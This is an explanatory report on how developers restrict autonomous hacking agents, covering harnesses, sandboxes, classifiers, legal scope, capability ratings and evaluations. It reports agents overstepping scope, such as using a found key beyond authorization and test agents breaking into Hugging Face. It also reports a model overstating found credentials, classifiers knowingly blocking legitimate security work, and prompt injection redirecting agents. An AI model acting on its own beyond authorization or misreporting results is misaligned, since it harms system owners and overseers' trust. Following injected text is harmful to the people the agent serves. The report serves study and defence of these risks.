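# Limits on the hacking abilities of autonomous security agents: why developers set them and how they are enforced

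## What a security agent is and where its abilities can be limited

An autonomous security agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out security work over many steps without a human directing each one. Some of these agents look for flaws in software, while others test networks or respond to attacks in progress. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) recounts that early language-model systems in this field were copilots that only suggested a next step to a human operator, whereas more recent systems carry out the operation themselves. The work is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. An agent that can find a way into a company's website for the company can find the same way in for a thief. Developers and operators limit these agents because of this potential for misuse, and because an agent can enter systems that nobody told it to enter.

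### A penetration test, step by step

A penetration test is an authorized attack on a system to find its weaknesses. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) divides it into reconnaissance (learning what the target consists of), scanning, identifying vulnerabilities, exploiting them, post-exploitation (finding out how far an intruder could get from there) and reporting.

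Suppose a company that sells theatre tickets online hires a testing firm, and the firm gives the job to an agent. The tester enters the site's address, the logins for two test accounts and a note of what the client permits. The software around the model, called the harness, adds a list of available tools and sends everything to the model. The model replies with text, which is either a final message or a request to use a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

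For the ticket shop, the model might begin by requesting a scan of the site. The harness runs the scan, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The output lists an old version of a login component, so the model requests a search for known flaws in that version, then a test of whether one of them works here, then a check of which customer records the flaw exposes. The harness handles each request the same way until the model sends a message with no tool request, which in this case is the report for the client. According to Bolin, a single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The tester is unlikely to read that many one by one.

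Some systems split the work among several agents. *AWE* (2026) describes one for websites, MAPTA, in which a coordinator plans, other agents run commands in an isolated environment, and a validation agent carries out each candidate attack to see if it works. This keeps false findings out of the client's report, but it also means that the agent actually breaks in when an attack succeeds.

The model acts on the website only by writing text, some of which the harness turns into commands. Other software can therefore always inspect a request and block it before it becomes a command.

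### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* names four components of an agent: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. It calls each one "both a source of capability and a potential point of oversight". For a security agent, it helps to divide the environment further into network and credentials, because the ability to reach a system is separate from the ability to log in to it.

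The model chooses the next step, and the harness runs the commands, holds the credentials and returns the results. Among the agent's tools, a scanner such as Nmap probes a network to find which machines and services respond. A code analyser searches source code for patterns that tend to indicate a flaw. OpenAI's Aardvark, an agent for this kind of work, scans codebases, identifies vulnerabilities and proposes patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. An exploit is code or a procedure that turns a software flaw into unauthorized access or control, and an exploit framework such as Metasploit supplies ready-made exploits and the means to launch them. A shell is a command line through which the agent can run any program on the machine, including one the model has just written.

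A shell makes an agent's abilities hard to limit. An operator can learn a good deal about what an agent can do from its list of permitted tools if it has only a scanner, but very little if it has a shell. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) states that its own system has an unbounded range of possible actions because it can run arbitrary commands.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and session tokens that let the agent log in. In the ticket-shop test, the agent starts with credentials for two customer accounts, but agents often find more because finding exposed passwords is part of the job. The network determines which machines the agent's commands can reach.

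How much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the harness affects where a limit will work, and the evidence is mixed. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, argues that the two should be evaluated together. He cites an early result in which the score of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on a set of programming problems rose from 48.1% to 95.1% once developers placed it in a loop that let it revise its work. Happe and Cito built a penetration-testing harness in 630 lines of Python and tried it on a practice network of Windows servers with three administrative domains. With Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, it took over all three domains in three of five runs each. They attribute the offensive ability to the models rather than their code, and they report that harnesses in this line of research have become simpler as models have become stronger.

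Five runs per model on a network that resembles a badly maintained small business are modest evidence, especially about well-defended targets. The harness also mattered somewhat, since an even plainer one used in pilot runs got through the initial break-in but no further. Still, the harness is only 630 lines long, so writing one takes little work. Rules in a harness bind only the people who use it, and somebody with bad intentions and access to a capable model can write another.

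### Authorization and scope

A thief would run exactly the same scan command that opens the ticket-shop test. The difference is authorization, which is permission from a system's owner to test or change it. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it a crime, among other things, to obtain information from a protected computer by intentionally accessing it without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Protected computers include any used in interstate commerce. In Britain, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorised.

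Good intentions give limited legal protection to researchers who lack permission in Britain or the United States. Katharina Sommer of the security firm NCC Group says in Raywood's *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* that without the owner's permission "you're breaking the law", even when the purpose is research. The US Justice Department instructed prosecutors in May 2022 not to charge good-faith security research, but the policy did not change the statute, as a lawyer points out in Bradbury's *Hacking the CFAA*. The British government announced in May 2026 that it would reform the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. Campaigners want that bill to include a legal defence for good-faith work.

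Section 3A of the British Act also makes it an offence to supply a program while believing that it is likely to be used in such a crime. The section does not specify whether selling access to a hosted model counts as supply, but makers of security tools have a reason to know who their customers are.

A simple "yes" from the owner is too vague, so testers and clients write down a scope listing the systems, actions and times that the authorization covers. NIST (2008), the US standards institute, calls the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties settle before a security test "Rules of Engagement". For the ticket shop, the scope might allow testing of the public website and its login pages between midnight and six, but exclude anything likely to take the site offline. It would also leave out the payment processor, because another company owns it and the ticket shop cannot give permission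 to test it.

The list should cover actions as well as systems because testing has side effects. An exploit can crash the machine it targets, and repeated password guesses can lock real users out of their accounts, as Happe and Cito note. Similarly, under the American statute, a tester with permission to log in to a computer can still exceed authorized access by obtaining or altering information there that the tester has no right to obtain or alter.

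Limiting an agent to authorized work is difficult because authorization depends on an agreement between people, which can't be determined from the command. The model has only the text it is given, and an attacker can write "I own this site" as easily as the owner can. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer who plans to fix them or from someone looking for a way to break in.

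### Misuse and unsanctioned action

Misuse is harmful use of an agent by the person who directs it. For example, someone with no connection to the ticket shop tells an agent to break into it and copy the customer list, perhaps falsely claiming that the shop has agreed. The agent follows its instructions, and the fault lies with the person.

An unsanctioned action is one the agent takes outside its instructions or scope, whatever its user intended. Suppose the honest tester has the agent test the ticket shop. The agent finds a key to the payment processor's systems in a configuration file and uses it to see what it opens. The tester didn't ask for this, and the processor's owner never agreed to a test. It is not obvious how the law would treat the tester, because section 1 of the British Act depends on what a person intended and knew, and the tester didn't know the agent had used the key until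 afterwards.

An agent can exceed its scope in several ways. It can misread what the user meant, a risk that Anthropic says grows as humans oversee fewer of the steps. It can keep pursuing a goal after the operator's intent has changed or after it has reached an explicit approval boundary, which Liu calls goal-pursuit drift. Or an outsider can redirect it by prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent has to process. Security agents are unusually exposed to prompt injection because the material they process comes from the systems they are attacking. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath argue that existing safeguards assume a chatbot with human supervision, trusted input, a single exchange and text-only output, none of which applies to a penetration-testing agent.

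A limit that deals with misuse can be useless against unsanctioned action by the agent. For example, a model's provider might check identity documents and business registration before it allows penetration testing. Those checks may well keep out a stranger who wants to steal the customer list, but they don't stop an agent working for a legitimate, verified tester from using the key to the payment processor without permission.

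In the reverse case, the network blocks every destination except those in the written scope. The agent then cannot reach the processor, even if it holds the processor's key. But if the stranger runs his own agent, he writes the scope himself and can list the ticket shop as a permitted target. The block would still allow his agent to attack the shop, though it would keep the agent away from other targets.

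### Five places for a limit

There are five places where someone can put a limit on a security agent.

1. The user's account. A provider can find out who a customer is before it makes riskier abilities available, and can sort customers into access tiers. The company that provides access to the model controls this limit.
2. The model's training. Developers train models to refuse some requests; OpenAI mentions stealing credentials as one that its models should turn down. The developer controls this limit, unless it releases the model's parameters for download, after which anyone who has a copy can retrain it.
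3. A classifier, which is a separate model that reads requests or outputs and flags or blocks those of a given kind. Whoever hosts the model controls it.
4. The harness. It can block some commands and hold others until a human approves them, with the rules set out in a permission profile or enforced by a separate governor. The organization that operates the agent controls this limit, and it can put the settings out of its own staff's reach: OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, writes of requirements that administrators enforce and users cannot override.
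5. The surrounding network. Firewalls and sandboxes determine which machines the agent's commands can reach. The administrators of the computers and networks where the agent runs control this one.

With a hosted commercial model, the provider usually controls the account, the training and the classifier, while the customer controls the harness and the network. This division largely determines which limits can address which risk. Protection against misuse falls mostly to the provider, because a dishonest customer has no reason to restrain his own agent. An honest customer has good reason to keep the agent within scope, and has the written scope, which the provider normally lacks. The match between limits and risks is imperfect, because a well-trained model may decline to use a key it had no permission to use, and a provider that also hosts the harness can enforce rules there against its own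 customers. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, the provider's controls largely disappear, since the person running it needs no account or classifier and can train the refusals away.

An instruction alone does not limit what an agent can do, because the model can disregard it. Bolin describes how the Codex harness adds a message to the model's prompt stating which folders it may write to and when it should ask permission. The model can still request a forbidden command, and the software that enforces the boundary determines whether the command runs. In Codex, that software is a sandbox that covers only the shell tool that comes with the harness. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions, so an outside scanner added to a confined agent may run without any.

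## Deciding when hacking ability is dangerous enough to restrict

The limits described above hinder honest testers as well as attackers, so a developer needs reasons for applying them and a way to decide which models need them. Any model that writes decent code has some hacking ability, and much of that ability is no more worrying than the contents of a textbook.

### Reasons for a limit

Breaking into a company takes many hours of skilled work, and attackers have a limited number of people who can do it. Agents could remove that limit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it highly likely that AI tools will enable a wider range of state and non-state actors to break into systems. Its report on the year to August 2026 describes AI as making attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute", according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations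 already had’*.

The best-documented case of such misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic labelled the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. Claude should have refused, but it couldn't detect that the work was unauthorized.

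The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools, so Claude provided labour rather than new techniques. People had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a secret find. This account comes from Anthropic alone, which published few technical traces that outsiders could use to verify it.

An agent can also cause damage without being asked to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats unauthorized action by the model, like malicious use, as a pathway to severe harm, both in the company's internal work and in customers' use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one of several incidents in the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.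 After these incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, arguing that detection after the fact would not be enough.

Legal liability is harder to identify as a motive. British law leaves it unclear whether selling access to a hosted model counts as supplying a hacking tool. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists legal requirements among the factors that inform its risk assessments, and it counts enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks as a systemic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also has a category for cyber offence. A developer that has set restrictions can at least show a regulator what it did to keep criminals from using its models.

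Restrictions also give software makers time to fix flaws and users time to install the fixes. Until then, anyone else who finds a flaw can exploit it. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, said in an interview with BCS, the British professional body for computing, that the time between disclosure and exploitation was already shrinking and that AI would probably shorten it further. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*. Mozilla has released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws. If OpenAI had immediately opened the model to everyone, attackers could have used it to look for the same flaws before the fixes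 came out.

This argument supports a delay but gives little support to a permanent restriction. It also depends on how a model's defensive skills compare with its offensive ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it argued that broad access would help defenders because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It added that this opportunity might narrow as offensive abilities improved.

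### High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023, ties restrictions to two levels of ability, High and Critical. Both levels refer to zero-days, which are flaws that are unknown to the software's maker and have no fix. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or if it can meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites.

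A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish when someone gives it only a broad goal.

A High model may do no more than help a skilled intruder, whereas a Critical model can do without one.

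OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, safeguards must also meet that standard during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached either level and whether its safeguards are sufficient, with advice from a group of its own leaders. Words such as "many", "hardened" and "sufficiently" give it considerable discretion.

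OpenAI's models moved through these levels within a year. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into practice systems to retrieve hidden strings of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could be High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High, as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had that level of ability.

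GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, kept the High rating. OpenAI reported that the model could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets. In August the company released GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse far fewer advanced security requests, and gave it the same rating, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. The rating covers a model's ability, not how often it refuses requests, so two models with the same rating can differ greatly in what they will do for a customer.

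On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, based mainly on expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them so that opening a web page let it run commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that Astra also found zero-days in a widely deployed database system and in mobile devices, including several that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. This evidence supports the condition about zero-days much more directly than the one about complete attacks.

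OpenAI began adding safeguards for Astra before the model's rating was final. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists encryption of saved copies of the model and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. For the release on 3 September, OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals, monitored all use of tools and reserved the most advanced security work for a small group of testers. It released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical, only to selected customers that it had approved. OpenAI therefore released both models despite their Critical ratings, but the ratings determined who could use their full abilities.

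Google and Anthropic differ in how they decide when hacking ability is dangerous enough to restrict. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines a single level for cyber capability, which a model reaches when it helps attackers enough to cause severe additional harm. Google sets an alert threshold below that level to give itself time to prepare. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the level itself.

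Anthropic has left more to discretion. The second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force until early 2026, listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it. In April 2026, the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's hacking ability, and noted in the system card that the policy had not required this. Discretion let Anthropic act without first showing that the model had crossed a threshold, but it also means outsiders can't predict such a decision or hold the company to it.

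Whichever approach a company takes, it has to weigh benefits as well as dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that firms must consider how their models help defenders, since many of the abilities are dual use.

### Measuring exploit skill

ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks OpenAI uses, measures whether an agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit in a controlled environment. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 48.5%, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI rates the older model High and the newer one Critical, but the definitions of these levels contain no cut-off score. ExploitGym also covers only part of what the definitions describe, because the agent already knows where the flaw is, and finding it can take most of the effort.

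Such tests become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on a similar benchmark, ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. The company built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed high-severity flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

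Refusals can also distort a score, because a model that declines a task fails it regardless of its ability. Evaluators who want to know what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards therefore test a version with the safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers can't buy.

A model's measured hacking ability also depends on its harness, the software that supports it. The Cyber Weapon Index from the consultancy Booz Allen (2026) averages two scores, one for finding vulnerabilities in compiled software and one for progress through the seven stages of an attack on a Windows network. Booz Allen tested eighteen models without a harness, to measure the models alone, and only Claude Mythos reached the end of the attack. The title of The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* indicates that the ranking no longer held once an inexpensive harness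 was added. A developer that tests a model only without a harness may therefore judge it safe when it could be dangerous with one.

A successful break-in shows that a model can hack a target, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because another harness or a larger budget might have changed the result.

### Simulated networks and Zero Energy

A cyber range is a simulated network built for practice attacks. It can show whether an agent can combine many steps into one attack, which tests of individual exploits can't. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has tracked their cyber abilities since 2023 with progressively harder tests, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

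One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network in 32 steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to press coverage summarized by Tech Jacks Solutions, the model completed 22 steps on average and fully took over the network in three of ten attempts. Such averages need careful interpretation because, as TechInformed notes about an earlier simulated network, the steps involve unequal amounts of work, and later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

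The Last Ones had no active defenders, no defensive tools, and no penalty for models that set off alarms. AISI said at the time that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps to find out more about better-defended networks. The NCSC helped review the security architecture. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

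The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes three Active Directory forests (self-contained groups of Windows accounts and machines) for corporate work, management and research. The defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. AISI planted no route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that the NCSC's review did not find a complete route.

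Each model started on a Linux machine connected to the network, with no login for the network and no internet access. Its goal was to recover the research domain's built-in administrator account's stored password hash, which is a scrambled form of the password. AISI told the model only this goal.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost per solve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
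| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes in twelve runs rule out a low success rate, even though the sample is small. If the runs were independent and the model's true success rate were 78%, the chance of it solving all twelve would be only about 5% (0.78 to the twelfth power). For eleven successes in eleven runs, the corresponding rate is 76%. These figures apply only to this network under these conditions, and repeating the test on the same network doesn't show how results would vary across networks.

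AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses about the hardened services, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this way of working on its earlier ranges. The behavior is relevant to OpenAI's other Critical condition, which concerns novel attacks carried out from start to finish on a broad goal. In September, the published evidence for Astra mostly concerned individual products. Zero Energy is closer to what that condition describes, and Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that the results support the Critical rating.

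The most awkward caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The models still had no credentials, but AISI acknowledges that they began from a position of "assumed compromise". The test therefore left out much of the work of getting in from outside. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

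AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had no human or automated security team to respond to an intrusion. The attack was also easier because Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off for technical reasons, and the software patches dated from before September 2026.

Other differences from a real company could make the range harder to attack. It was small, with none of the forgotten old machines that build up in most businesses, and it had no real users to deceive. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, notes that the range may be more secure than many live networks.

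AISI wants readers to treat its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is reasonable for the models' skill once they are inside, since a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It is less convincing for the whole attack, because the misconfiguration may have let the models skip a stage they would have failed. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol looks better supported, though AISI says Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup.

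### From a score to a restriction

To repeat the Zero Energy result against a real company, an attacker would first need an equally capable model without its safeguards. They would then have to gain a foothold, finish before anyone noticed and responded, and find a way to profit from the access. OpenAI describes severe harm as a chain of steps like these and says it designs its safeguards to place barriers throughout the chain.

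If each of those four stages succeeded half the time, independently of the others, one attempt in sixteen would succeed. At $168 an attempt, a success would cost about $2,700 on average, which is little to pay for a company's research. The example is crude, because repeated attempts on one target would attract attention and an attacker has other expenses, but it shows how low costs weaken barriers that would discourage a human team. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British business networks on their own, but he does not accept the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or that a model could evade a capable security team.

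A high score on a hard test can also have little bearing on how most incidents begin. According to ITPro, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organizations began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote service. Attackers often do these without a zero-day, so restricting the ability to find new flaws would do little to stop, for example, someone logging in with a reused password.

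Developers therefore have good reason to consider uplift, which is what a tool lets a person do beyond what other available tools already allow. If 100 criminals attacked the ticket shop, whose old login component has a published flaw, 40 might get in with free tools and 45 with an agent. If they attacked a hardened research network, none might get in with free tools and 20 with the agent. The agent succeeds more often at the shop, but it adds only five break-ins there, compared with 20 at the research network. A limit based on raw success would focus on the shop, where it would prevent few break-ins and obstruct the many honest testers who do the same routine work.

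Uplift also depends on who the attacker is. GTG-1002 already had capable people and used ordinary tools, so an evaluator looking only for new exploits would have seen little to worry about. The group gained the capacity to pursue about thirty targets with few staff, and it did so months before OpenAI treated any of its own models as High. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for such cases because its definition of cyber offence includes a significant increase in the impact attackers can achieve, as well as lower barriers to entry. A useful evaluation would record the hours and money a model saves a skilled team, along with the new things it makes possible.

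Few evaluations measure how much a model helps a human attacker beyond existing tools. The direct way is to give similar people the same task, some with the model and some with only existing tools, and compare their results. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. Its cost figures are a partial substitute. The median cost of a solve fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but without the cost of a human team on the same network, the figures don't show how much an attacker would save.

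The choice of which "existing tools" to compare against is also contentious. If each developer compares its new model with its rivals' latest models, each can honestly report a small uplift while the ability available to criminals steadily grows. Open-weight models that trail the best by some months make this worse, since nobody can withdraw them. A developer could instead compare its model with the tools that existed before any of these models, but it would then restrict abilities that anybody can already get elsewhere, and might mainly send customers to a competitor. The more sensible baseline is probably what an attacker can obtain today, provided developers also track the total change since a fixed date.

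The damage an agent could do through unsanctioned action depends on what it can do and what it can reach, not on its uplift. An agent testing the ticket shop might find the payment processor's key and use it. The human tester could have done the same with other tools, but would have stopped at the edge of the scope. A model with little uplift over its rivals may therefore still need strict confinement, including inside the company that is training it, where no outside attacker can use it.

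## Sorting hacking requests and limiting what the model will answer

OpenAI's High and Critical ratings each apply to a whole model, but people ask the same model for very different things, such as an explanation of how an old computer worm spread, help installing a patch, or ransomware. A developer that decides to restrict a model therefore has to choose which requests to turn down and find a technical way to do it.

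Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it sorted hacking requests and limited answers for Claude Fable 5, which it released publicly on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners could use, but different safeguards. This makes it a good example of what a developer blocks when selling a model with strong hacking abilities to everyone.

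### Four categories of request

Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four kinds of cybersecurity request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, wiping data, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data off its owner's machines | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, guessing or stealing passwords, escaping from a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic has better control over who gets access |
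| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart, studying for a certificate | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic decides which activities to prohibit by comparing what attackers and defenders gain from them. The prohibited category covers activities that offer defenders little direct benefit, are openly criminal, or could do a great deal of harm, such as tampering with a water supply or hijacking internet routes. Some of these activities have legitimate uses. For example, security teams regularly practise evading their own antivirus software to see whether anyone notices. Anthropic still blocks these requests because they could cause harm and because the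 same actions are so common in real attacks.

High-risk dual use covers most of what a penetration tester does, including getting in by unexpected routes, gaining extra privileges and moving from one machine to the next. It also covers security assessments of industrial control systems, core telephone equipment and payment infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful cases differ only in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier can't determine either from the text of a request.

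Low-risk dual-use work, such as the scan at the start of the ticket-shop test, is more useful for defence than attack but still gives attackers some help. Benign work gives them almost none. Requests about the same subject can fall into different categories. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is benign, but debugging it so that it works better is prohibited.

The ticket-shop test involves three of the four categories. Scanning the site and looking up known flaws in the old login component would be low-risk, trying one of those flaws on the live site would be high-risk, and repairing the component would be benign. But the whole job is a penetration test, which Fable 5's classifiers should block as soon as the tester mentions it. A tester who honestly describes the work at the start may therefore be blocked sooner than someone who asks only for a scan.

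Anthropic excludes cheating in games, automated purchasing, the theft of cryptocurrency wallets and scams that involve no malware from these classifiers. Other classifiers handle some of these activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider all of them harmful.

### Flaws that other models would miss

Searching for vulnerabilities can be high-risk or low-risk, depending on how hard they are to find. For Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block only "high-uplift" searches, meaning those for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find.

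This is the uplift argument from the previous section, applied to individual requests. Blocking searches for flaws that many models can find would mainly stop the software's owner from fixing them. Anthropic also cites a long-standing view among security professionals that responsibly disclosed flaws help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic treats exploits differently because attackers can sometimes build one from a public report or a patch. Fable 5's classifiers should therefore block automatic exploit generation even when the flaw is well known.

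The rule is reasonable but hard to apply, because someone who asks a model to look for flaws in a program doesn't yet know what is there. The same request could turn up a beginner's mistake or a flaw that leading experts have missed for years. A classifier has to rely on indirect signs, such as the type of software, or monitor the model's output and intervene when the finding becomes unusually sophisticated.

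The rule also depends on what other models can do, which changes quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5, a cheaper general-use model, came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. Opus 5's classifiers allowed it to search source code for them from the start. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and let it find vulnerabilities too, but not develop exploits for them, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic presented this as making its safeguards more precise. The change also fits the uplift rule, since blocking Fable from these searches protects little once a cheaper model can do most of them.

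Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are still blocked from searching for flaws in binaries, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. Anthropic considers this method more likely to be associated with malicious actors. A program's maker normally has the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. However, a hospital that wants to check software it has bought often has only the compiled version too.

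### The safety margin

A classifier in effect estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks it. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones.

Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary low enough to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this zone the safety margin, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. The company expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. A wide margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches requests that were probably harmless.

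The cost of a wide margin depends heavily on how rare attackers are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model receives 1,000,000 requests and 1,000 of them are malicious:

| Setting | Malicious requests stopped | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow margin: catches 95%, with 2% false positives | 950 | 50 | 19,980 |
| Wide margin: catches 99%, with 5% false positives | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |

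The wide margin stops 40 more malicious requests than the narrow one but also blocks 29,970 more legitimate ones, or about 750 for each extra malicious request stopped. Even with the narrow margin, only about one blocked request in 22 is malicious, because the 2% false-positive rate applies to 999,000 legitimate requests.

The wide margin may still be worth it. It cuts missed requests from 50 to 10, and a single missed request could contribute to an attack on a hospital, whereas most people blocked by mistake lose a few minutes. But an attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

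False positives are more noticeable with agents because a single job can involve hundreds of steps. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 legitimate steps, and the errors were independent, a 300-step job would have about a 26% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰).

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards redirected under 5% of sessions to another model, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. That figure counts correct interventions as well as mistakes, so it isn't a false-positive rate, and the safeguards also cover biology and chemistry. Most customers probably never ask about hacking, so a security analyst could run into the classifiers every day even if the rate across all sessions is low.

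### Fable 5's suspension and return

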